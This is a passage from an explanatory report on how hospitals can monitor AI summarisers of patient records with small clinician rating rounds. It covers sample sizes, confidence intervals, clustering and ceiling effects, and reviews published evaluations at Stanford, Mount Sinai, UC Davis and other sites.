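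The table below shows what one re-rating round can establish at different sample sizes. The assumed baseline is the same as before: 100 summaries, with scores that typically vary by 0.6 points and a serious error in ten of them. "Detect" means an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level.

| Summaries rated | Hours for one rater | Highest likely rate of an error that nobody found | Chance that the sample includes an error affecting 1% of summaries | Smallest fall in the average score it can detect | Smallest rise it can detect from a 10% failure rate |
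|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 14% | 18% | 0.41 | to 36% |
| 30 | 5 | 9.5% | 26% | 0.35 | to 32% |
| 50 | 9 | 5.8% | 39% | 0.29 | to 28% |
| 100 | 18 | 3.0% | 63% | 0.24 | to 25% |
| 200 | 36 | 1.5% | 87% | 0.21 | to 23% |

These are best-case figures because they hold only if the sample is random, no patient contributes more than one summary, and the raters are exactly as strict as the baseline panel.

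### Rare errors

If a proportion p of all summaries contain a certain error, the chance that a random sample of n summaries includes none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. For example, if 1% of summaries contain the error, a random sample of 30 has a 74% chance of including none of them.

The third column turns this around and asks how common the error could be if the sample contains none. The usual upper limit is the rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the formula for early trials of new treatments:

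upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a sample of n summaries contains no serious errors, the upper 95% confidence limit for the true error rate is close to 3/n when n is more than about 30. This is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons at a time when some were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. They warned that a series without a complication doesn't mean the complication will never happen. Finding no serious errors in 30 summaries is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%, so a hospital that produces 1,000 summaries a month could still have about 95 with a serious error.

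To rule out an error rate of 1%, the hospital needs 299 clean summaries, meaning summaries with no errors, which take about 54 hours to rate. If raters find one error, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the hospital needs more than 470 summaries to rule out the same rate. Even a good tool can easily fail this test, because a tool with a true error rate of 0.5%, half of what the hospital would accept, has only a 22% chance of producing 299 clean summaries in a row.

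The rule also assumes that raters notice every error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises that when a drug study records no harms, readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them as well as how many patients they studied. If raters notice only half of the serious errors, the upper limit after 30 apparently clean summaries is 19%. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports no hallucinations among its 292 AI summaries. That would give an upper limit of 1%, but only for inventions that raters could recognise without the patients' records.

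When raters do find errors, the hospital can calculate a confidence interval for the rate. If it drew many samples and calculated a 95% interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The most common formula is

p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

where p̂ is the rate in the sample. It relies on the central limit theorem, which describes averages of large samples, and it works badly for small ones. With no errors in 30 summaries, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the hospital were certain. With three errors, it runs from −0.7% to 20.7%, although a rate can't be negative.

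Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) on simulated evaluations with known true rates. Even with 100 cases, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, both available in standard software. For three errors in 30, the Wilson interval runs from 3.5% to 25.6%.

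Larger studies are also imprecise about rare errors. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, one of 100 AI narratives had the potential for permanent harm. The Wilson interval for that rate is 0.2% to 5.4%, or about one narrative in 570 to one in 18.

### Changes in the average score

A test's power is its chance of detecting a change of a given size. Cao, Chen and Katz (2024), in *Why is a small sample size not enough?*, illustrate low power with two simulated populations of 1,000. They ran four studies on these same two populations, each time drawing ten members from each and testing whether the populations differed. Two studies found a significant difference and two did not.

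For two independent samples, the smallest fall in the average that a round can detect with 80% power is

(1.96 + 0.84) × σ × √(1/n + 1/m)

Here σ is the typical variation between summaries, n is the number of new ratings and m is the number in the baseline. The part after the brackets is the typical error in the difference between the two averages. The observed fall has to be at least 1.96 times that error to be significant. If the true fall were that large, chance would push the observed fall below the threshold half the time, so the power would be 50%. The extra 0.84 raises the power to 80%. With 20 new ratings and a baseline of 100, the result is 2.8 × 0.6 × 0.245, or 0.41 points.

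A standard deviation of 0.6 points is realistic for a five-point scale, but some items vary more. At UCSF, the standard deviations for overall quality were 0.49 for the AI narratives and 0.57 for the physicians'. *Evaluating LingualAI*, a comparison of AI translation with medical interpreters, takes 0.5 to 0.7 as typical of such ratings. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, ratings of the AI notes had standard deviations from 0.58 for how well they selected information to 0.88 for completeness. With a standard deviation of 0.88, a round of 20 could detect only a fall of 0.6 points or more. A hospital should therefore use the standard deviation of each item in its own baseline.

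Smaller falls are easy to miss. If the true average drops by 0.2 points, a round of 20 has only a 27% chance of a significant result. The result is significant only if the observed fall is at least 0.29 points, so every significant result overstates the true fall. A team that then rates more summaries will probably find a smaller fall and may wrongly conclude that the tool has recovered.

The same column also shows which non-inferiority margins are realistic. If the tool has not changed, a round of 30 summaries has an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 0.35 points. *Evaluating LingualAI* set a margin of 0.30, which would need 46 new summaries with this baseline for the same chance of passing. A margin of 0.2 would need about 240.

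The margin should depend on how large a loss is acceptable, not on the sample size. *Human level information extraction from clinical reports with finetuned language models* based its margins on sample size when it compared AI models with a second human reader on four sets of reports. The margin was 6.3 percentage points for 294 breast reports and 13.5 points for 72 kidney reports, so a model could be more than twice as far behind the human on kidney reports and still pass. These margins fairly reflect what each dataset could show, but a larger loss is no more acceptable for kidney reports. If a hospital can't get enough ratings for the margin it needs, it should say that the round was too small to test that margin.

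Even with 200 outputs, Duke's trial of Scout left little room for a lower accuracy score. The 95% interval for accuracy extended about 0.4 points on either side of the estimate, and the margin was 0.5. With the same spread, Scout would have failed if it had scored just over 0.1 points lower than the record alone. Gao and colleagues had chosen the trial's size to detect differences in time and workload, and tested quality as a secondary outcome.

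### Changes in the failure rate

Yes-or-no results contain less information than scores, so they need larger samples. To distinguish a failure rate of p₀ from one of p₁ with 80% power, each group needs about

7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

summaries, where 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84. For 10% and 20%, this is 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 200. One physician would need roughly 36 hours to rate the new group and another 36 for a baseline of the same size. If the baseline has only 100 summaries, the new group needs at least 400.

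A CUSUM needed about 50 ratings on average to detect the same rise, but that calculation assumed the baseline rate was known exactly, with a false alarm every 28 months. The figure of 200 allows for uncertainty in both groups.

With a round of 20 summaries, the failure rate would have to rise from 10% to about 36% before the hospital could count on detecting the increase. Clinicians would probably have complained by then. Rounds this small are therefore a backstop for sudden, severe failures, but the hospital can't rely on them to show that serious errors have doubled.

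### When most scores are near the top

Ratings of AI summaries often cluster at the top of the scale, which is called a ceiling effect. In the emergency handoff study, 65% of correctness ratings were 5 out of 5, and the Groningen medians were between 4.5 and 5. If a tool's summaries go from excellent to good and raters give both a 5, the score can't show the decline.

*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* shows how hard it is to avoid a narrow spread of scores. To get a wide range, the researchers told the two weaker models to write bad summaries and added instructions to make mistakes to some of GPT-4o's prompts. The median for Accurate was still 5, and no summary received the lowest mark for Comprehensible. Reliability was only 0.50 for Comprehensible, compared with 0.91 for Succinct, which had a more even spread. A hospital with one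 competent tool will probably see even less spread.

When most scores are 5, the average mainly reflects how many summaries are bad. Suppose 95% of summaries score 5 and the rest score 2, for an average of 4.85. If the bad summaries double to 10%, the average falls by only 0.15 points, which even a round of 200 summaries can't reliably detect. The ordinary confidence interval can also be misleadingly narrow, and has zero width if all 20 summaries in a round score 5.

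The hospital can reduce the problem before go-live by choosing a scorecard that distinguishes good summaries from excellent ones, or by including more long and complicated records. It can also count the summaries that score 3 or less, though this, like any failure rate, requires a larger sample.

### Several summaries from one patient or ward

Five summaries of the same patient's chart tell a hospital less than summaries of five different patients. If the chart has a confusing medication list, all five may contain the same mistake. Statisticians call this clustering and measure its cost with the design effect:

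design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of summaries from each patient or ward, and ρ is the share of the variation in scores due to differences between patients or wards. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the number of independent summaries that would be equally informative. If a hospital rates 100 summaries, five from each of 20 patients, and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 3 and the sample is as informative as about 33 independent summaries.

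In one experiment in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) had an AI model answer 100 school maths questions, each a variant of a template. When every question came from a different template, the score typically varied by 2.7 percentage points from one draw of questions to the next. With ten questions from each of ten templates, it varied by 9.2 points. An ordinary 95% interval was just as wide in both cases, but with ten templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

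A small ρ can also matter if the clusters are large. In Qiu's second dataset, of software tasks, the repository that a task came from explained 3% to 4% of the variation for a typical system, but that was enough to make 40 tasks from two repositories about as informative as 26 random ones. If wards explain a similar share of the variation in ratings, 100 summaries from four wards would be about as informative as 50 random ones. Nobody seems to have published ρ for ratings of clinical summaries, so each hospital has to estimate its own.

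A hospital should estimate ρ from the baseline, if that covers many patients and wards, and not from a small round. Qiu found that widening the intervals with a value of ρ from separate data made them accurate again, so that they contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time. Resampling whole templates from the ten in the test raised the figure only to 85%, because ten templates are too few to show how much templates differ. A simpler precaution is to include each patient only once per round and draw from every ward.

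### Few raters

Scores also cluster by rater, because each rater applies the same habits to every summary. Suppose doctors' average scores typically differ by 0.3 points because some are stricter than others. Two doctors rate the baseline, and two different doctors rate the new round. The change of doctors alone then typically shifts the comparison by 0.3 points, so the new round can detect only falls of more than 0.8 points, however many summaries it includes. Bringing back the same raters or using an anchor set addresses this problem.

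*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found a similar problem in other kinds of AI evaluation, including ratings of toxic text. When its simulations accounted for how each rater behaved across items, reaching a significant result took more ratings. The number rose further when separate groups of raters worked on separate batches, as happens when a hospital recruits a new panel for each round.

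A second rating of the same summary adds less information than a rating of a new one, because both raters respond to the same text. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of how AI models respond to false medical claims, accounts for this in its sample-size calculation. With a correlation of 0.5 between its two raters, using both reduces the variance to 75% of the single-rater value, compared with 50% if they were independent. By the same formula, 20 summaries rated twice give about as much information as 27 rated once, though the same 40 ratings could have covered 40 summaries.

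Having a second person rate the same summaries catches errors that the first one missed and shows whether the raters agree. A hospital that only wants the average score would do better to rate new summaries instead. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, calls for at least two independent experts for each review. A hospital that is short of time could have two people check every summary for serious errors but have only one fill in the full scorecard for most.

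### Departments and the baseline

A round of 100 summaries spread evenly over five departments has only 20 from each. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, notes that the rule of three also applies to subgroups, with each group's size as n. A department with no serious errors in 20 summaries could still have a rate of 14%.

The Groningen study reported separate scores for 12 departments, with 3 to 61 summaries each. If none of the three dentistry summaries contained a certain error, the true rate in dentistry could be as high as 63%. Gao and colleagues had two to six participants in each of seven specialties. They describe their comparison of time saved by specialty as descriptive and warn against drawing conclusions about any one specialty.

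The size of the baseline also limits how small a fall later rounds can detect. With 100 baseline ratings, the smallest detectable fall in the average is at least 0.17 points, however many new summaries the hospital rates. With 30 baseline ratings, it is at least 0.31 points. Extra baseline ratings therefore improve every later comparison. A hospital that saved its early summaries and their records can add to its baseline after go-live by having the current panel rate more of them.

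### Pooling rounds

Pooling six monthly rounds of 20 gives 120 ratings, enough to detect a fall of 0.23 points instead of the 0.41 detectable with one round. If none of the 120 summaries contains a certain error, the upper limit for its rate is 2.5%, compared with 14% if none of 20 does. Pooling takes no extra rating time, but the hospital waits longer for an answer, and a recent change has less effect on a six-month average. The hospital should choose the pooling periods in advance and start a new one whenever it knows the model or prompt has changed.

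### Pooling tools and hospitals

Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, propose pooling results across tools. A hospital might use the same model to draft hospital courses, write up consultations and prepare discharge instructions. All three tasks depend on summarising, so Kellogg and colleagues would monitor that ability across all of them. In their example, each tool has a few cases of missing information, and the problem becomes statistically significant only when the hospital combines the results from all three. The cause is long records, and one change to how the software prepares them fixes all three tools.

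Their example has no figures, but a simple calculation supports it. Suppose each of three tools normally leaves out something important in 5% of its summaries, and in one round physicians find such omissions in 4 of 40 summaries from each tool. If the omission rate were still 5%, a sample of 40 from one tool would contain four or more such summaries by chance 14% of the time. A combined sample of 120 from all three tools would contain 12 or more by chance less than 2% of the time.

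The gain from pooling samples across tools depends on the fault having a shared cause. If the omission rate triples in one of three tools and stays the same in the other two, the pooled rate rises only from 5% to about 8%, which partly hides the fault. The summaries also have different readers, so a fact that matters in a hospital course may not belong in a patient's instructions. Kellogg and colleagues recommend keeping example inputs from every workflow, so that a hospital can test whether a fault is shared and whether the same fix works everywhere. They also say the riskiest uses will still need their own monitoring.

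They would extend the idea to a "monitoring commons", in which hospitals that use the same models report problems to each other. Hospitals would not have to share patient data, but they would have to record their use of AI in the same way. This could help small hospitals most. If ten hospitals each rate 30 summaries and find no serious errors, the 300 together suggest an average rate of 1% or less. Each hospital's own upper limit is still nearly 10%, because its prompts, templates and patients may differ from the others'. Hospitals are also clusters, so if ρ is 0.05 at the hospital level, the 300 summaries give only about as much information as 120 independent ones.

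Kellogg and colleagues suggest that a "lite" tier of basic safety checks, simple sampling and manual review of summaries may be enough for organisations with few resources. That seems a reasonable way to find obvious faults, but a small hospital's 20 ratings are no more precise than a large one's. The proposal as a whole is still untested. Kellogg and colleagues expect the infrastructure to be expensive, and they leave open how often to evaluate and what result should raise an alarm.

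### Sampling risky cases more heavily

A hospital can also sample where it expects errors. Suppose 1% of all summaries are dangerous, but the rate is 7% among the tenth of patients with the longest stays. A random sample of 30 summaries has a 26% chance of including a dangerous one. If all 30 come from those long-stay patients, the chance is 89%.

A hospital that samples only the riskiest 10% of cases learns almost nothing about the other 90%, and it has to guess correctly which cases are risky. It also has to choose them the same way each time, or a change in selection will look like a change in the tool. Long records take more time to review, and in the PDSQI-9 validation, raters disagreed more about thoroughness as the notes got longer. High-risk cases should therefore supplement a random sample, not replace it.

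### Stopping early or comparing the same patients

A sequential design can be simpler than the probability ratio test. A hospital might rate 30 summaries, stop if none has a serious error, and otherwise rate 70 more. If the true rate of serious errors is 10%, the hospital has a 96% chance of going on to the full 100. If the rate is 2%, it will stop early more often than not and rate about 62 summaries on average. If it stops at 30, it has evidence from only those 30 summaries, so the upper limit on the error rate is still near 10%.

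As with monthly testing, repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. An ordinary 5% test run after every 20 ratings, up to 100, has about a 14% chance of producing at least one. *Bayesian adaptive trial designs for evaluating low-risk programmatic changes for quality improvement* used simulations to study how often to check and when to stop when comparing two versions of a health service whose results differ by no more than 5%. It recommends starting from a sceptical assumption, so that a few early results can't decide the comparison. An eye-screening programme prompted that work, and such a programme may be able to count results for every patient, whereas each rating of an AI summary takes a physician about 11 minutes.

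Comparing an old and a new model on the same patients can take fewer ratings than comparing them on different patients, because variation between patients cancels out. If each patient's two scores have a correlation of 0.5, 50 pairs of summaries can detect a difference of 0.24 points. With 50 old and 50 new summaries of different patients, which also take 100 ratings, the smallest detectable difference is 0.34 points.

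Combining physicians' ratings with an AI judge's scores can also stretch a small sample, if the judge agrees with physicians well enough.

### What a hospital can say after a small round

Suppose a round of 30 summaries averages 4.22, compared with 4.30 at baseline. The 95% interval for the change runs from −0.32 to +0.16. Two summaries have a serious error, but neither is among the four from surgery. None of the 30 contains another patient's information.

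| What the round supports | What it does not support | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "No large fall was seen. A loss of much more than 0.3 points is unlikely." | "Quality was maintained." | The interval includes a loss of 0.3 points, and the hospital set no margin. |
| "Two of 30 summaries had a serious error. The true rate is probably between 2% and 21%." | "Serious errors fell from 10% to 7%." | The rate could have doubled. |
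| "We found no information from other patients in these 30 summaries." | "The tool does not mix up patients." | It could still do so in nearly 10% of summaries. |
| "We found no serious errors in the four surgical summaries." | "The tool is reliable in surgery." | The rate in surgery could be as high as 53%. |

The round doesn't show that quality has declined either, because the interval includes zero. If the hospital had set a margin of 0.4 points beforehand, it could also report that the average score had stayed within that margin. It would still need a far larger sample to say the same about serious errors.

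## What hospitals have reported from live use

No hospital appears to have published baseline scores for an AI summariser together with later rounds in which clinicians scored new summaries on the same scorecard. Several have published either ratings from before go-live or data from live use, but not both. Two came closer, but one scored the summaries with software and the other changed its scorecard between rounds.

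### The nearest things to a series

ChatEHR is Stanford's chat tool for patient records. Shah and colleagues ran the same error check on conversations from its pilot in July 2025 and on a 10% sample of sessions from its general release between 9 September and 1 December 2025. In this check, software splits each summary into single facts and looks for each one in the patient's record, so it doesn't look for facts the summary left out.

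Shah and colleagues estimate 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies per summary. These figures don't show whether the error rate changed over time. A change would also be hard to interpret, because the users changed between the two samples. The pilot had about 150 users, while about 7,000 clinicians could use the general release. Stanford had also added features in response to pilot feedback, such as letting users choose which dates and documents the model reads. Errors could have risen because new users were asking for harder summaries, or fallen because users had learned to select the right documents.

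*Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology* (Park, Sather and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a GPT-4o tool at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The tool summarises new patients' records from other hospitals, which arrive as PDFs. Before the pilot, physician assistants summarised 50 charts, and two breast specialists compared the AI summaries with the assistants' item by item. The AI summaries gave complete results for 92% of mammograms but only 44% of MRI scans. They also left out the type of biopsy for about 40% of biopsy reports, so the team changed the tool to include it every time.

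In September 2025 the clinic used the new version for 62 patients in a row. The physician assistants and surgeons who used the summaries rated them on a shortened PDSQI-9, without the items on organization, comprehensibility and synthesis. Scores averaged 4.5 out of 5 for accuracy but only 3.6 for thoroughness, and 28 summaries (45%) scored 3 or less for thoroughness. Users reported errors in 25 summaries. Two clinicians judged that the errors in 13 of these, such as the wrong side for the cancer, could affect treatment. Those 13 were 21% of the sample (95% interval about 13% to 33%).

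Taking patients in sequence was a good way to choose the sample because nobody could pick the easy cases. But comparing the two rounds can't show whether the tool improved or whether the biopsy fix worked, because the specialists checked each type of test result separately while the users scored whole summaries. The team could have made a direct comparison by also rating the first 50 summaries on PDSQI-9. The order in which users worked may also have affected the scores. Four of the eight who answered a later survey had run the tool before reviewing the record themselves, and they may have noticed fewer omissions than colleagues who already knew what the PDF contained.

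In April 2025, before launch, a team in Groningen had clinicians rate 292 pairs of discharge summaries. The team later ran a nine-week pilot. Nadalini, Mehri and colleagues (2026) report in *Phase 1 Implementation of LLM-generated Discharge Summaries showing high Adoption* that 21 residents and four physician assistants generated 379 drafts in routine care. These users copied AI text in 58.5% of admissions, and the researchers could trace it in 29.1% of final letters. These figures measure adoption, so they don't show whether the drafts were still as complete as in April.

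The hospital could still use the April ratings as a baseline if it repeated them with the same instructions. It would also have to save the unedited drafts, because in live use clinicians must review and edit the text before it goes into the letter. The team's paper, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, describes continuous monitoring after launch as crucial because clinicians may not notice errors.

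Severance Hospital in Seoul also has a possible baseline. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Bilingual On-Premises AI Agent for Clinical Drafting*, describe a tool that has drafted emergency discharge summaries and pre-anaesthetic assessments since November 2024. Before launch, two physicians rated 100 drafts of each kind, from records the developers had not used to build the tool. The emergency summaries averaged 4.73 out of 5 for safety, defined as correct medical information, and 3.32 out of 4 for whether a physician could use them unchanged. The pre-anaesthetic assessments scored lower, at 3.88 and 2.58. In 33 of the 200 ratings of these assessments, the physician judged that the draft would negatively affect medical decisions.

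The two kinds of document would need separate baselines. Severance runs its own small model on its own servers, so it would know about any change of model, as Stanford would.

### Stanford's pilot of hospital-course drafts

Stanford collected physicians' judgements of harm during a live pilot of MedAgentBrief, its system for drafting hospital courses. The pilot ran from 1 August to 11 October 2025 on a 24-bed unit with 11 physicians, and the results appeared in JAMA Network Open in May 2026. Each night the system used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a new draft for every patient, and the physicians received the drafts by email each morning. The physicians could ignore the drafts, according to Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries*. They used AI text for 219 of the 384 discharges (57%).

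The emails included a feedback form, and physicians returned it for 100 summaries. They reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. They judged that, if left unedited, 88 drafts had no potential for harm, 11 could cause mild harm and one could cause moderate harm. They thought the harm was unlikely in nine of the 11 mild cases. Stanford University gives the number of mild cases as 21, but that would make 110 ratings for 100 summaries.

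The draft with potential for moderate harm correctly stated that the patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It left out that the patient had already completed a nine-day course and was taking the oral antibiotics to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. Independent reviewers later decided the draft posed no risk. In a sample of 100, their decision would lower the rate of potential moderate harm from 1% to zero.

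The physicians also chose which drafts to rate. They returned forms for 88 of the 219 drafts they used (40%) but only 12 of the 165 they did not use (7%). If physicians tended to reject the worse drafts, the feedback makes the tool look safer than it was. If, hypothetically, 10% of the used drafts and 30% of the unused ones had some potential for harm, the 100 forms would show a rate of about 12%, as they did in the pilot, but the true rate across all 384 discharges would be nearly 19%. The unused drafts may have been just as good as the rest, though, since a physician might have ignored a draft because the discharge summary was already written.

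Unlike an outside panel, the raters knew the patients, so they could recognise a missing event without searching the chart. But they rated drafts during a working day, and nobody required them to compare each sentence with the record. At UCSF, reviewers assigned to find errors found nearly three per AI narrative. The tools and patients differed, so this doesn't show that Stanford's physicians missed errors, but a hospital should not compare results from such different kinds of review.

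Stanford's pilot was a single evaluation. During a baseline period from April to July 2025, Stanford measured the time physicians spent on discharge summaries, but not the quality of the drafts. An earlier test in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* used several AI models to check whether drafts contained key facts that clinicians had listed, so its results can't serve as a baseline for the physicians' harm ratings.

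MedAgentBrief stayed in routine use for another six months after the pilot, but Stanford doesn't appear to have published any ratings from that period. In April 2026 Stanford turned the system off to switch to a similar tool from its record-software supplier. The 100 forms could still be useful if physicians on the same unit filled in the same form for the new tool, though they would have to rate used and unused drafts in the same proportions as before. François Grolleau, a researcher on the project, said the team plans to develop a system for evaluating vendors' tools.

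### One-off evaluations at Mount Sinai and San Diego

Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a preprint by Bodanki and colleagues about an Epic summariser at Mount Sinai, a seven-hospital system in New York. The tool wrote 706 summaries for 445 patient encounters. Researchers developed an automated error detector on 30 of the summaries and compared it with physicians' judgements on another five. They then ran it on the remaining 671, more than a physician panel could practically read. The detector flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 separate statements in those summaries as hallucinations, or about seven per summary.

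The detector agreed with physicians on 96.95% of the 295 statements in the five test summaries and disagreed on nine. The true rate in the larger sample might be nearer 9% if all nine were false alarms, or nearer 15% if all nine were errors the detector missed. Even this range assumes that the five summaries represent the other 671. The result also isn't comparable with Stanford's 2% for MedAgentBrief, which is the share of summaries in which a physician reported any hallucination.

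The Mount Sinai tool used an average of 5.8% of the notes available for a patient. Many notes repeat earlier ones, so a good summary may not need most of them, although Yesil Science treats the low percentage as a failure in itself. But an important fact may appear only in a note the tool didn't use, and someone has to read the unused notes to find out how often that happens.

Bodanki and colleagues also compared 385 pairs of original and regenerated summaries. The two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9% of pairs, so a summary's score depends partly on which version the raters see. If a hospital runs old records through a tool again, some summaries will score higher or lower than before even if the model hasn't changed. A hospital should therefore save the version that clinicians read, and compare average scores over many records instead of the two scores for any one patient.

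This was also a one-time evaluation, and software did nearly all the checking. The detector could be useful in later rounds because it can score every summary the same way, as long as nobody changes it.

Kahl and colleagues ran the San Diego evaluation in a test environment in August and September 2024, as a safety assessment before launch. It can be mistaken for a study of live use because physicians tried the tool inside the record software with real patients' charts. Six emergency physicians and four primary care physicians tried the tool on recent charts. They gave 208 summaries the simple rating that the vendor required, 133 positive and 75 negative. They commented on only 147 because the hospital encouraged comments but did not require them.

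Two reviewers sorted the comments into categories. Besides the 46 mentions of missing information, there were 27 complaints about technical limits (mostly that the tool could read too few notes), 20 about confusing content and 17 about irrelevant content. Physicians chose what to mention, so one who complained about the length may not have listed any errors.

If the exercise were repeated with a newer model, physicians would probably complain less about technical limits. They might then comment more on missing facts simply because they no longer had a more obvious problem to write about. A hospital that collects comments should therefore also ask every rater the same direct questions, such as whether the summary left out anything important.

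### A scribe pilot for comparison

Hospitals that use AI scribes have the same monitoring problem, but their raters have to check the notes against a conversation instead of a chart. Taylor (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, reports on a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. The scribe drafted 7,545 notes for 31 physicians, who rated 356 of the notes (4.7%).

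The hospital asked each physician to rate ten drafts on each of two days. Ten was meant to cover most of a day's clinic notes, so that physicians would have little room to pick the best or worst. Despite repeated reminders, they rated a median of 11 drafts each, a little over half of the 20 requested. Nobody knows whether the unrated drafts came from busier clinics or harder visits.

The form covered omissions, hallucinations, bias and "accidental inclusions", which are things someone said in the visit that the AI put in the note by mistake or attributed to the wrong person. Physicians rated the severity of each error from 0 to 5. They took a median of 38 seconds to fill in the form, not counting the time to read the draft, whereas a PDSQI-9 rating took junior physicians about 11 minutes, including reading the chart.

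| Error | Share of the 356 notes | Share with a severity of 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Hallucination | 11.5% | 2.5% |
| Accidental inclusion | 9.3% | 1.4% |
| Bias | 1.1% | 0.6% |

Nineteen notes (5.3%) contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. For example, one draft included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which was not the plan. Omissions were again the most common error, but hallucinations were much more common than in Stanford's feedback on hospital courses. The studies used different forms and definitions, so differences between the tools may not explain the whole gap.

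Physicians rated drafts from their own visits, usually within about four hours. This makes sense for a scribe because, unless someone keeps the recording, only the people in the room know what was said. Any clinician can open the record behind a chart summary, so a hospital can use independent raters and have several score the same case. It can also repeat the rating a year later, which isn't possible for a scribe's draft once the physician has forgotten the visit.

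The Davis physicians volunteered for the pilot. NYU Langone's pilot of chart summaries also used volunteers, and Silberlust and colleagues write that the hospital chose them partly because they had joined earlier digital projects. Early volunteers may be more forgiving of a new tool, or better at using it, than colleagues who start later. If a hospital takes its baseline from a pilot and its later ratings from ordinary users, the scores could fall even if the summaries are just as good. The hospital can avoid this by having one independent panel rate summaries from both periods.

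### What feedback, edits and adoption can show

Once a tool is in routine use, the hospital gets some information from users' feedback, their edits to drafts and whether they keep using the tool, without asking anyone to rate a sample. These signals take little effort to collect and cover many more summaries than physicians could rate. But they depend on users' habits, which can change as the tool becomes familiar.

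At Saint-Luc, the university hospital in Brussels where Griot and colleagues installed their assistant, feedback fell after the pilot. During that one-month pilot, 28 physicians had 482 conversations with the assistant, about 17 each. The hospital then opened it to all staff, and 1,028 users had 14,910 conversations over five months, about three per user per month. Griot and colleagues suggest that people report less once a tool becomes routine, and they recommend automated monitoring as well. Their study measured adoption, not quality, so the fall in feedback doesn't show whether the answers got better or worse.

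People in a pilot know they are testing something, and may expect the developers to fix what they report. A year later, a busy doctor who sees a familiar error may work around it instead. If the number of bad summaries doubles while users become half as likely to report them, the hospital gets as many complaints as before. Feedback is also sparse, with a rate of about 5% for ChatEHR and 4.2% for Duke's Scout.

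An advantage of tracking edits is that the software can record them for everyone. At Davis, the scribe's vendor could supply edit figures for each of 960 drafts. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 143 drafts (14.9%) unedited. A draft might have gone unedited because it was good or because the physician didn't read it.

An unedited draft looks the same in the editing log whether the physician read it carefully and rightly left it alone or signed it without reading it, letting any errors into the record. If serious errors were as common in the 143 unedited drafts as in the drafts that physicians rated, about eight of the 143 would have gone into patients' records with a serious error. The number would be zero if physicians had read every draft and left only the sound ones unchanged.

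A physician who makes a few edits may not have read the whole draft. They might correct a date in the first line and miss an error in the plan at the end. Heavy editing doesn't prove that the draft was poor, since some physicians rewrite nearly everything to suit their own style. At NYU Langone, residents changed more of the text that other physicians had written than of the text the AI had written.

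Differences in how much physicians edit can also distort a hospital's average. At Davis, the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. If those two physicians wrote equal numbers of notes, their combined average would be about 36%. If the heavier editor then stopped using the tool, the average would fall to 1.9% even if the drafts stayed the same. A hospital should follow the same physicians over time before drawing conclusions from the overall average.

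Taylor recommends tracking the share of notes that physicians edit heavily and the share they don't edit at all. A rise in unedited notes could be an early sign that physicians are checking less carefully. The Davis team is also investigating how closely the vendor's figures match physicians' ratings. That comparison would have to be repeated from time to time, because edits might reflect quality well in the first months but less well as people come to trust the tool.

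Adoption figures have similar problems. One is that they depend on how use is defined. In the Dutch pilot, adoption was 58.5% if use means that someone copied AI text during the admission, but 29.1% if it means that researchers could recognise AI text in the final letter. Switching from the first definition to the second could therefore halve a hospital's reported adoption. Some clinicians may have pasted in a draft and rewritten it until it was unrecognisable, while others may have copied a few facts and deleted them later.

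People may also like a tool for reasons unrelated to accuracy. At Mount Sinai, 97.8% of surveyed clinicians found the summariser easy to use, but only 45.9% felt comfortable relying on it with little checking. Users can also misjudge how much time a tool saves. Stanford's physicians thought MedAgentBrief saved them more than ten minutes per discharge summary, but the software's logs showed a saving of about three minutes at most. The researchers' explanation is that correcting a draft feels like less work than writing one.

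Each of these signals can therefore change for good or bad reasons:

| What the hospital sees | It could be good news | It could be bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Less negative feedback | The summaries have fewer errors | Users have stopped reporting errors |
| Fewer edits | The drafts need fewer corrections | Physicians are reading less carefully |
| More edits | Physicians are checking more carefully | The drafts have got worse |
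| More use | The summaries are more helpful | Busy clinicians are replacing chart review with them |
| Less use | Clinicians are avoiding cases that don't suit the tool | Clinicians have lost trust after seeing errors |

To find out which explanation is right, the hospital has to check some summaries against the records. It could have clinicians rate 30 randomly chosen unedited drafts and 30 drafts that physicians had edited. The raters should see the original AI text of every draft and not know which ones physicians had changed. If serious errors are just as common in the unedited drafts, physicians are probably not catching them. Thirty of each would show only a large difference, but even one serious error in a signed, unedited draft would be worth investigating.

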